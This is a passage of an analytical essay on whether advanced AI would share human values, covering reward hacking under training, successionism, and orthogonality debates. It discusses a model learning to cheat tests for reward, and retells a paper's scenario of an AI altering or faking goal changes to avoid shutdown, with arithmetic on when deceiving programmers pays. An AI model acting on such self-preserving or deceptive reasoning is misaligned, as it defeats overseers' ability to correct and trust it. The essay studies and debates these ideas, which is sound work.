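*Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that even a very advanced AI would probably not take over if it learned only to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction, so an accurate imitator is unlikely to do either. This is a good argument about pure imitation, but companies want machines that can do things no human can. The further a system goes beyond human ability, the less of its behaviour can come from copying people.

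### When training rewards results

Developers can train a model beyond human ability by rewarding it for results. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in the supplement to their book that training reinforces whatever works, regardless of where it came from. Training may therefore remove a habit that the model picked up from human writing if that habit gets in the way of a reward.

One common method rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability of answer *y* before this training, *r*(*y*) the reward for it, and β the strength of the penalty. The best compromise between reward and penalty gives each answer a new probability:

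π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose a model can finish a programming task honestly or by a cheat that fools the tests, and its earlier training makes it choose the honest way 99% of the time. If the cheat earns more reward, the chance of cheating after training is:

| Extra reward for cheating, divided by β | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | about 7% |
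| 5 | about 60% |
| 10 | about 99.6% |

In this example, honesty learned from people slows the change but doesn't prevent it, unless developers notice the cheating and stop rewarding it. The formula also shows that Heylighen would be right about any plan with a probability of zero, because no reward could make the model adopt it. Language models give almost any sentence some tiny probability, but this kind of training can reward only what a model tries, so a sufficiently outlandish plan might never come up. Training on human writing therefore protects us better against a machine that makes paperclips out of people than against one that cheats.

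### Human faults in human writing

Human writing also contains much that nobody would want a superintelligence to learn. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his 2001 footnote that an AI might copy retaliation from human literature. *Large Language Models are Biased Because* (2024) argues that harmful biases are "thoroughly baked into what LLMs are", and that developers therefore can't remove them the way they would fix a bug.

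The written record can also make people look worse than they are. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay by Palmer and Schneier on the blog Schneier on Security, says that people are more vicious online than face to face, so chatbots learn from us at our cruellest. Two people may rage at each other on social media and then make up when they speak, but only the online argument is likely to end up in the training data. Futurism reports that, according to the essay, this data often lacks unscripted conversation, which makes up most human speech.

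These faults put two hopeful arguments in conflict. Pinker, Zador and LeCun expect machines to be safe because they lack the human drive to dominate. But if models pick up human values by reading, they may also pick up that drive and other tribal goals, such as hostility to outsiders. Heylighen replies that published writing mostly condemns crime and violence, and much of it does. Developers can also reward the better human traits in the second stage, but then a good result depends on their judgement and skill as well as on what the model read.

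### What each side predicts

These views lead to different expectations about more capable models:

| View | As models become more capable | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models inherit human values (Heylighen; Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu) | Faults stay recognisably human, and developers can correct them; moral reasoning improves with general reasoning | Models pursue ends that no human would want |
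| Friendly behaviour hides strange drives (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Small departures from what developers intended become large ones | Good behaviour lasts in unfamiliar situations where a model has real power |
| Training for results overrides human writing | Misbehaviour increases with this training, especially where a model can fool the tests | Models with much more of this training cheat no more than others |
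| Models inherit human vices | Favouritism, revenge and the pursuit of status persist and become more skilful | These traits fade without special effort by developers |

The second prediction, which Soares repeated on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is the hardest to test, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI systems to be helpful most of the time until they become much smarter. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, warns that an AI acting nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. Yudkowsky and Soares add that lessons from language models may not apply to a superintelligence, which might rewrite itself or use quite different algorithms.

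This is why Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu call the theory unfalsifiable. They expect a long middle period in which AI, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. They think developers will be able to find and correct faults during that time.

Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count bad behaviour as evidence but ignore good behaviour. Suppose the theory of strange drives implies a 30% chance of an alarming incident in any month, and the theory of inherited values implies 10%. An incident triples the odds in favour of strange drives. A month without one multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so it takes between four and five quiet months to cancel one incident. This assumes that an AI with strange drives wouldn't hide them. If it did, quiet months would be about as likely under either theory, and we could not tell from its behaviour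 alone which was right.

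## Whether the outcome could be good without human values

Whether training would give a superintelligence human values is a separate question from whether it would be bad if it lacked them. Someone who predicts that a machine won't share human values is claiming only that people are a poor guide to what it will want. To conclude that the outcome will be bad, one must also think that human values are the right standard for what it ought to want.

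### Machines that behave better than people

The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold think a superintelligence that behaved like people would be dangerous. People do terrible things to each other and to other creatures that can suffer, and they find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers. A machine with these faults would have far more power to act on them. Price and Vold want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman", partly out of self-interest. Another group's AI might have learned that our suffering doesn't matter, and we couldn't trust our own AI if we had taught it that some suffering doesn't matter.

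Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one, given humanity's moral record. They add that it isn't obvious what to align AI with instead.

Suppose a superintelligence had arrived in 1800 in a country that accepted slavery, and its makers had succeeded in giving it their society's values. It would have permitted slavery, and it might have made slavery permanent by preventing every revolt. Almost everyone today would call that a disaster, though its makers would have considered it a success. People in the future may think just as badly of something we accept now, such as factory farming. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills over 70 billion land animals a year.

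The enslaved people were human too, and they did not want to be slaves. The machine in the story had the values of the people in power, so part of the remedy is to count every person's values. But this would not protect animals. *Convergence and Compromise*, by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, points out that many groups won better treatment by protesting and striking. Chickens can't do either, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

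Another remedy is to aim for what people would value if they were better informed and had thought harder. A machine built this way in 1800 might have opposed slavery. The standard would still be human, but based on what people would approve of on reflection rather than how they behave. Price and Vold propose something similar. They want machines to meet moral standards that people already recognise but often fall short of.

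Price and Vold see two problems with using a machine to find better moral ideals. People are confused about their own ideals, so it is hard to tell the machine what to look for. And if it succeeded, people might lose some of their freedom. An AI that allocated a health service's resources might be fairer than senior doctors, for example, but the doctors would lose some of their discretion. Price and Vold ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo". Slave owners in 1800 would have thought a machine that freed their slaves was malfunctioning, and we might make the same mistake about a machine that corrected our own moral errors.

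In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) would accept that loss of control. The blogger wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, but only after tests show that the AIs are aligned and coherent.

The opposite worry is that a machine would serve people without any view of its own about what is good for them. In a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, Conitzer imagines humans who are "aligned" with ants and help them with their daily tasks. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do, or whether to do anything. They keep helping the survivors and are not especially troubled.

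### The people who would accept a successor

Price and Vold want better machines so that people can live with them, while successionists would let machines replace us. The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early successionist, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* presents intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) places him in a tradition of hoping that technology will free the mind from the body.

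Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, also compares AIs to children, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) describes a 2015 talk in which Sutton imagined that everything fails and AI kills everyone, and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the last kind of intelligent life. He has since said that AI could displace us and that "we should not resist succession".

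The Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly fell out with Elon Musk over the same issue. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes an account in which Page predicted that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a speciesist, someone who favours humans over digital life. But the winner of such a competition is only the best at competing for resources, which would also be true of a virus that killed everyone.

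The market researcher Dan Faggella has a better argument, which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports from a symposium he organised in New York. He argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity now carries it like a torch. If AI could carry it much further and have better experiences than any of ours, he asks, why shouldn't we let it? He wants a "Worthy Successor", so he would not accept just any machine that won.

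It is unclear how many people agree. Vox says this "is not a fringe view" and that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, while the Wall Street Journal essay behind the Slashdot item calls it a niche position with influential believers. Neither gives a count, and attending a symposium doesn't show agreement. But one researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter he would be fine with humans not surviving, because AIs trained on human text would carry on the human spirit.

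The label "AI successionism" covers only some of the people who expect humanity to be replaced. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many who reject replacement by AI still want "posthumans" to replace our species, and hope to become posthumans themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. For someone who wants to stay an ordinary human, the difference between these two kinds of replacement may be small.

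Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests that the idea spreads because people who build a technology they think might end humanity feel a tension, which they can relieve by deciding that this would be good. This may well be true of some people, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Similarly, natural selection might explain why people prefer their own kind, but that wouldn't refute the preference.

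### Hanson's charge of partiality

Hanson thinks fear of AI is partly partiality, a preference for "us" over "them". In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases debates in which Hanson made this argument to Mowshowitz and to Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers. As in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares, Hanson starts from the fact that human values have always changed. Many people from the ancient world would be dismayed that we have dropped their gods, talk back to our elders and put romance before duty to family. Hanson argues that if our descendants will seem strange to us anyway, the prospect of AI having different values is not a sufficient objection.

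Hanson compares people who want to keep the future human with someone who opposes space colonies because the colonists might get rich and outnumber everyone on Earth. He expects AIs to inherit many human concerns, including the arguments between Plato and Aristotle and between fans of Star Trek and Star Wars. He also thinks a civilisation that controlled its descendants tightly enough to stop them changing might never leave the solar system, and would slowly decay there.

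Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. Hanson asked how broadly to describe what they value. You might not mind losing a song if hip hop survives, or losing hip hop if music survives, or even losing music if something equally difficult and expressive replaces it. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop broadening the description. This is a difficulty, but some futures clearly lack what people value, however broadly it is described, such as Grace's example of a world in which a number in a ledger gets bigger and nothing else happens.

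Mowshowitz said that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, although he doesn't share them. He therefore doesn't object to values just because they are unfamiliar. He thinks human biology has kept most human cultures within a range he can accept, and he doubts that AI would stay within it. Calling him partial doesn't answer that doubt, which is about what AI will be like.

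### Which successors would be worth having

Christiano took up this question in a 2018 post, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* By "unaligned" he means only that the AI isn't trying to do what its operators want, so it could still be morally decent. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, quotes Christiano's remark that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants "whatever they choose to do". Christiano thinks these people are comparing AIs to children when they could just as well compare them to companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising something like profit, and it isn't obvious that this would have any moral value.

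He also described an unaligned AI that he thought might be a good successor. The method is deliberately implausible:

1. Simulate the Earth, and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilisation.
2. Stop when that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours.
3. Test whether its members are nice. In particular, would they hand their own world to a simulated civilisation like theirs if the alternative was a risk of extinction?
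4. If they pass, show them the real world and give them control of it.

The test in step 3 is a form of the golden rule. Nobody would have chosen these beings' values, but they would probably have friends, projects and quarrels of their own. A reader objected that we would trust them only because we expected their values to be roughly like ours. The objection seems right, so although a successor could be good without anyone writing human values into it, Christiano hasn't described a good successor that has none of them.

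Yudkowsky's fragility argument gives a reason to doubt that many outcomes would be good without human values. If almost nothing of worth survives unless someone aims for it, a machine with unrelated goals won't produce it by accident. Christiano similarly says in the comments on his post that if you wouldn't be glad for an AI to get what it wants, you probably won't get much that you value as a side effect, because nobody is trying to produce it.

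Barnett is less pessimistic. Under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, he finds it unclear that unaligned AIs would be worse than aligned ones, and he thinks much depends on whether the AIs are conscious. He thinks many people assume unaligned AI would be worthless because they picture a paperclip maximiser. He still thinks extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time.

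A superintelligence might feel nothing, since it is defined only by its performance. A galaxy full of such machines could contain brilliant science and still have no value to a utilitarian. Hanson suggested to Grace that if customers want AIs to have experiences, companies will supply AIs that do, perhaps by adding a cheap module. Grace doubted that it would be so easy, because customers can observe only the signs of experience. Companies would therefore profit from producing those signs, whether or not the AIs experienced anything.

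The machines might also suffer. A superintelligence that didn't care about suffering might build pain into its worker programs if that made them more efficient. By utilitarian standards, such a future could be worse than an empty universe. So even someone committed to AI replacing humanity has good reason not to hand over control before anyone knows what the AI would experience.

### Hendrycks against the utilitarians

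*Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

The philosopher Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, explains how a theory about well-being can favor AIs over humans. Suppose the energy that gives a human one unit of well-being could give an AI a hundred. A total utilitarian would give all the energy to AIs. Hong finds that if people should always bring about the best outcome, every existing theory that ranks outcomes purely by well-being recommends the same. Even a concern for equality may not prevent this, because a world of only equally happy AIs would have no inequality. Hong proposes a new theory, based on fairness and diversity, that avoids this result. One can also avoid it by denying that people may always do whatever leads to the best outcome. Most people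 think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs, even though more people would live.

Hendrycks proposes his own alternative in *Eigenism* (2026), arguing that an agent should multiply each being's well-being, *w*, by how closely that being is connected to the agent's own pattern of information, *c*, and add up the results: Σ *c* × *w*. Suppose your connectedness is 0.01 to each of the eight billion people alive and 0.0001 to each AI of some new kind, and that each person's well-being is 1 and each AI's is 10. The people add 8 billion × 0.01 × 1 = 80 million to your total. Matching that would take 80 billion of the AIs, because 80 billion × 0.0001 × 10 is also 80 million.

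A galaxy could hold far more than 80 billion AIs, so with fixed weights they would eventually outweigh humans. Hendrycks avoids this by having newcomers divide up some of the existing concern instead of adding to it. The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* replies that this has absurd results. If a vast number of copies of a man named John were already suffering, creating 100 quadrillion more would be hardly bad, because they would only divide up the concern already given to the earlier copies.

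Readers in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* object that Hendrycks's theory, which is based on closeness, could justify sexism and racism. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism, but one reader says that, according to his paper, the family dog matters about 75% as much as all strangers from other cultures combined. If that reader is right, he has defended humanity with a principle that looks a lot like tribalism.

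The same readers also defend utilitarians, arguing that they can want humans to survive, for example because AIs may have no well-being or may be miserable. One reader complains that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes where it leads, and adds that slave owners would have disliked where it led too. This is a fair warning, but slavery wronged people who already existed, whereas nobody misses out if the blissful AIs are never created.

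### Bias or loyalty

The charge of tribalism is weakest when it concerns people who are alive now. Someone can want eight billion people not to die without preferring humans to machines, because any impartial view that counts everyone's interests has to count theirs. These people have an interest in surviving, and nobody has asked them whether they would give up their lives for a better successor. Parents expect their children to outlive them, but not to kill them, so the comparison with children doesn't change this.

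The charge of prejudice is stronger against someone who wants the human species to continue forever and prefers a human future to an equally happy one full of conscious machines, even if nobody had to die for it. Loyalty to people alive today doesn't require this preference, since humans born in a million years will be strangers too. If the only objection to the machines is what they are made of, that objection is hard to distinguish from prejudice. But one might also value things that humans do, such as friendship and music, and be happy for machines to carry them on.

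Vox replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us." This is a good reply to anyone who would sacrifice people for the sake of the cosmos, because the cosmos has no interests. It doesn't settle the case of conscious AIs, because things could be valuable to them too.

A preference for humanity is defensible within the same limits as family loyalty. Most people think parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, but would be wrong to burn down the stranger's house to keep their child warm. By the same standard, people may refuse to create a successor and may defend themselves against one, but would be wrong to make conscious machines suffer for human convenience. This limited preference is enough to justify opposing a takeover that would kill people.

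### Whether different values would converge or trade

People and machines with different values might come to agree, or make a deal, instead of having to choose between their preferred futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider both possibilities, mainly for people with access to superintelligent advisers. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Such futures could still be likely if people aim for them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them.

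They doubt that most people would come to share the same goal. People now agree widely on goods such as health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal. With enough technology, someone who thinks only pleasure matters might want a life of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who thinks people should get what they want might find that life almost worthless. Some current agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

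People have done little moral reflection so far, so their views may be closer now than they would be after much more of it. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers would let people reflect much further and could correct mistakes of fact and logic, but people with different starting points might still reach different conclusions.

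Moorhouse and MacAskill don't find past moral progress very reassuring either. Modern people naturally think history has moved towards better values, because history produced the values they judge it by. The end of slavery looks like progress to nearly everyone now, but the same process led to factory farming.

They find it more plausible that some people come to care about what is really good and then trade with everyone else. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse suggests that people who want a recognisably human future may be able to make a deal with those who want a Worthy Successor. Suppose the first group gets 90% of what it wants if humans keep the solar system, while the second wants as much of the galaxy as possible for blissful machines. If they fight and each has a 50% chance of winning everything, each can expect half of what it wants. If they instead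 agree that humans keep the solar system and the machines get the rest, the first group gets 90% and the second almost 100%.

A deal like this works only while each side has something the other can't take, as in Hall's example of trading widgets with Joe. People can bargain with each other about AI now, but they may have little to offer a superintelligence that has already escaped their control, unless it cares about them or about keeping promises.

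Trade also creates opportunities for threats, as Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge. Someone indifferent to suffering could threaten to create billions of miserable minds unless those who care about suffering met their demands. They think such threats could cancel the gains from trade or leave the world worse off than if nobody had traded.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5% to 10%. These figures are less bleak than they sound because, as Moorhouse points out in the discussion thread, even our world with all harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

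## Whether intelligence includes the ability to judge one's own goals

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what people would want after much more reflection. A superintelligence might reflect on its goals too, and much of the disagreement about its values is about what would happen if it did. Pessimists usually mean instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding ways to achieve one's goals, while many of their critics mean reflective intelligence, which includes the ability to revise those goals.

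### A definition that leaves goals out

The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence is instrumental. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared many definitions, mostly by psychologists, and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

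- π is the agent, which looks at everything that has happened so far and chooses its next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra digit halves it, so simple environments count for more.
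- Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose it took only 20 binary digits to describe chess, and a chess program collected the full reward of 1 there and nothing anywhere else. Its score would be 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A simple learning program that collected half the reward in a single environment described by three binary digits would score 2⁻³ × 0.5 = 0.0625, about 65,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rate Deep Blue very low because it can only play chess. AIXI, the ideal agent in Armstrong's argument, has the highest possible score. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

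The reward in this formula comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but that would limit each agent to a single goal. They also considered explaining the goal in words, but that doesn't work well even with a dog. They settled on a reward signal, which works like a dog trainer's treats, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible.

In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the player guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If the game pays for wrong guesses instead, the best guess is none or two, either of which is wrong three-quarters of the time. An agent needs to do well at both games to get the highest score. If a third game rewarded the player for hurting someone, an agent that refused to play would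 collect less reward and therefore count as less intelligent.

Legg and Hutter thus built the separation of intelligence from goals into their definition. This is reasonable for a measure of performance, but it means the definition is not evidence for the orthogonality thesis. They allow that an agent might be intelligent without having any goal, though its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical effect. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), which discusses how to test machines by their definition, also calls it debatable whether intelligence requires goals. Of the definitions Legg and Hutter started from, Alfred Binet's fits theirs less neatly than the others. Binet, who devised the first practical intelligence test, thought the core of intelligence was "judgement, otherwise called good sense", and people who praise someone's good sense usually mean more than efficiency.

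### One argument, two meanings

Two philosophers, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk switches between the two meanings of "intelligence". They summarise the case like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

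They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They think the first premise requires reflective intelligence, which they call general intelligence, because it is about a mind like ours but better at almost everything. They think the second is true only of instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow, because the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

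Müller and Cannon test whether the argument can be repaired by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If both are about reflective intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful. People can examine their goals, sometimes change them, and act on the change, so a mind that far surpassed us should be able to do the same. They think that even a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it.

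If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful, because AlphaGo already plays Go better than any human and is no threat to anyone. It has no information about the world outside the board. To be dangerous, it would have to take account of things outside the game, such as the fact that someone could switch it off. Müller and Cannon see this ability to widen one's view as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out which battles matter.

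They imagine a much-improved program called AlphaGo+++. According to the usual argument for AI risk, they say, it could have the thoughts on the left but not those on the right:

| Supposedly within its reach | Supposedly out of its reach |
|---|---|
| I can't win at Go if I'm switched off | Some things are more important than my winning at Go |
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose | It is more honourable to win by playing better |
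| Killing everyone would improve my chances | Killing everyone is bad, other things being equal |

Müller and Cannon think the division between the columns is arbitrary. They ask why a program that can work out that its off switch matters wouldn't also see that it should reflect on its goals.

They consider two assumptions that might make the argument work. One is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. The other is that a machine could recognize what is right without being motivated to do it, a possibility that Dung has since defended. They regard both as possible, but say that people who warn about AI need to state and defend whichever assumption they rely on.

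Their conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because they grant that a machine with great instrumental intelligence could do enormous damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe. They don't count this as a danger from general superintelligence, but classifying it differently wouldn't reduce the harm.

### Whether instrumental intelligence is enough

Häggström replied that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A paperclip machine that could outplan everyone would be out of control whether or not it was wise. He agrees that it could reflect on its goals, because a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that people can. He thinks it would sometimes do so but would rarely change its final goals as a result.

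He answers the AlphaGo+++ example by distinguishing between being able to consider a thought and coming to believe it. A superintelligence could consider every thought in the table, but greater intelligence makes some thoughts harder to believe, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same, and a more intelligent machine would be less likely to mistakenly think it was. If "bad" means "causing suffering", the machine could agree that killing everyone is bad, but it would care no more about that than about the Ten Commandments.

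On this account, the line between the columns isn't arbitrary, because only the thoughts on the left help the machine to win. Müller and Cannon's own example supports this. Their general may give up a battle to win the war, and she could be a brilliant general without ever asking whether the war was just. They also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess. The adult already cares whether the child has fun, and hasn't discovered by intelligence alone that winning is unimportant. In both examples, someone revises one goal in light of another they already have.

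Häggström's reply works for a machine with one final goal that it understands perfectly. He thinks such a machine would be steadfast rather than narrow-minded, and that people change their goals partly because they lack a clear view of what they want. His closest human comparison is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. However, a highly capable machine might instead have many vague goals, in which case reflection could change its behaviour much more.

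Häggström makes the stronger argument about the two premises. Müller and Cannon are right that nobody can prove a machine dangerous by choosing a definition of intelligence. But to show that reflective intelligence would make a machine safe, they would need to show that reflection leads to good goals, not just that a superintelligence could reflect.

### Too stupid to be superintelligent

Other critics find it contradictory to call a machine superintelligent if it ruins the world by taking an instruction literally. Pinker rejected the story of the flooded town partly for this reason, because he thinks intelligence includes working out what a speaker means. Müller and Cannon quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who used the term "singularity paradox" for the puzzle that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess common sense".

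*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore named after one of these machines. The machine's makers tell it to make people happy, and it forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Loosemore argues that the machine would know its makers were fallible and had meant something else, yet would treat its own conclusion as beyond question. He thinks a system that reasoned so badly would fail at many other things long before it could take over the world. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, argues that intelligence and goals are closely linked in practice, so a very capable mind would be unlikely to have a goal as silly as making paperclips.

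The usual answer is that the machine may understand the instruction without being motivated to follow it. Whether this answers Loosemore depends on the machine's final goal. Loosemore is right if that goal is to do what its makers mean, because the drip would then be a mistake about what they meant, and a more intelligent machine would be less likely to make it. But suppose training has instead given the machine the goal of raising the readings on a set of happiness sensors. It could then understand exactly what its makers meant and use that knowledge to predict when they will interfere. Likewise, a tax lawyer who uses a loophole may know what the law was for, so using it is not a sign of low intelligence.

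The objection therefore works against stories in which an AI takes its instructions too literally, but it doesn't answer the worry Yudkowsky and Soares now emphasise, that training will produce the wrong goal.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

Like Arbital, Häggström argues that a machine whose goal was to make paperclips would usually keep that goal. To decide whether to protect ecosystems instead, it would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and until its goal changed, that standard would be the number of paperclips.

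The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This answer defends the theory, but it makes one of the theory's claims, that agents keep their final goals, almost true by definition. The practical question is then how many intelligent machines would have goals that allow for their own replacement in this way.

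Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can be instrumentally rational without protecting its goals, because dropping a goal isn't a failure to pursue a goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this desire overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer wants to, so she never fails to act on a goal while she has it.

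A critic in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an online discussion of the paper, replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. This seems right if she wants a blue wall, but not if she only wants to act each day on whatever desire she has that day.

Let U₀ be an agent's present utility function and U_t the one it will have at a later time *t*. One kind of agent chooses the action that leads to the most utility as measured by U₀, so it has a reason to keep U₀. A second kind measures the utility at each time by U_t. Another participant in the discussion notes that the second kind would want to rewrite itself at once to have goals that are very easy to achieve. A company would have little use for such an agent, so it has a reason to build the first kind.

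Southan argues only that a superintelligence could drop its goals without violating instrumental rationality. He says that keeping a goal usually does help an agent achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals.

### Changing a goal to win trust

Bostrom thinks agents usually have a reason to protect their final goals, but he lists some exceptions. An agent might change its goals because others can see them and would treat it better if they were different, or because others care what its goals are. It might want to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. It might also drop part of a complicated goal that takes up more memory than it is worth.

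*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the first exception with a story. A paperclip machine reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it safely could. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. Later it adds human flourishing, then makes its code easier to read so that the programmers can check that its goals have changed. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

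Suppose the unchanged machine would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if the programmers left it running, but there is only a 10% chance that they will. The changed machine would make 500 tonnes and has a 95% chance of being left running. The expected output is 100 tonnes if the machine stays as it is and 475 if it changes, so its present goal gives it a reason to change.

But the machine might only pretend to change. If it has a probability *q* of fooling the programmers, and they turn it off when they aren't fooled, it can expect 1,000 × *q* tonnes. Pretending is better than changing whenever *q* exceeds 0.475. Miller and his co-authors accept that an agent would do better by faking the change if it could, so their argument requires that others can at least partly see its goals. People can't yet read an AI's goals reliably.

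The change also depends on how powerful the others are. Miller and colleagues describe three situations. An agent with no serious rivals doesn't need to win anyone's trust, so it keeps its original goal. An agent that has to deal with a few powerful others will probably change its goals somewhat. If many equally advanced agents compete so fiercely that a slight disadvantage is fatal, the survivors will have replaced nearly all their original goals with ones that help them make deals and threats.

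These are real exceptions to the rule that an agent protects its goals, but the paperclip machine changes its goal because it expects to get more paperclips that way, not because it discovers that paperclips are pointless. The exceptions also don't apply when an agent has no rivals, which is the case pessimists fear most.

### One stable point, several or many

A simple model illustrates the possibilities that Häggström described for where a machine's goals could end up. Let *x* be the share of a machine's concern that goes to people, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to paperclips. Each time the machine revises itself, it applies one of these rules:

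| Rule for the next value of *x* | Where *x* ends up |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | Wherever it started |
| It moves halfway to 1 | At 1, from any starting point |
| It becomes 3*x*² − 2*x*³ | At 0 if it starts below 0.5, at 1 if it starts above |
| It becomes 1 − *x* | Nowhere, unless it starts at exactly 0.5 |

The first rule corresponds to the orthogonality thesis, and the second to the view that every superintelligence would become moral. The third represents the middle position. Under it, two machines that start at 0.49 and 0.51 end up completely different, so a small error by the designers could ruin the result. Under the fourth, the machine's goals never settle.

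A single stable point would not have to be good. In the fiercely competitive world that Miller and colleagues describe, agents might end up with nearly the same goals because those with other goals had died out. These goals would help agents survive among rivals, and they would protect people only if people had something to bargain with. More than one kind of agent might survive even in that world. If two aggressive agents waste their resources fighting each other, for example, some passive ones may do well alongside them.

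### How people revise their goals

Human experience is the best evidence available on how an intelligent being revises its goals. Bostrom observes that people often let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Sometimes people change their goals on purpose. For example, a woman who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or to experience being a parent. If so, even this change serves a goal she already had.

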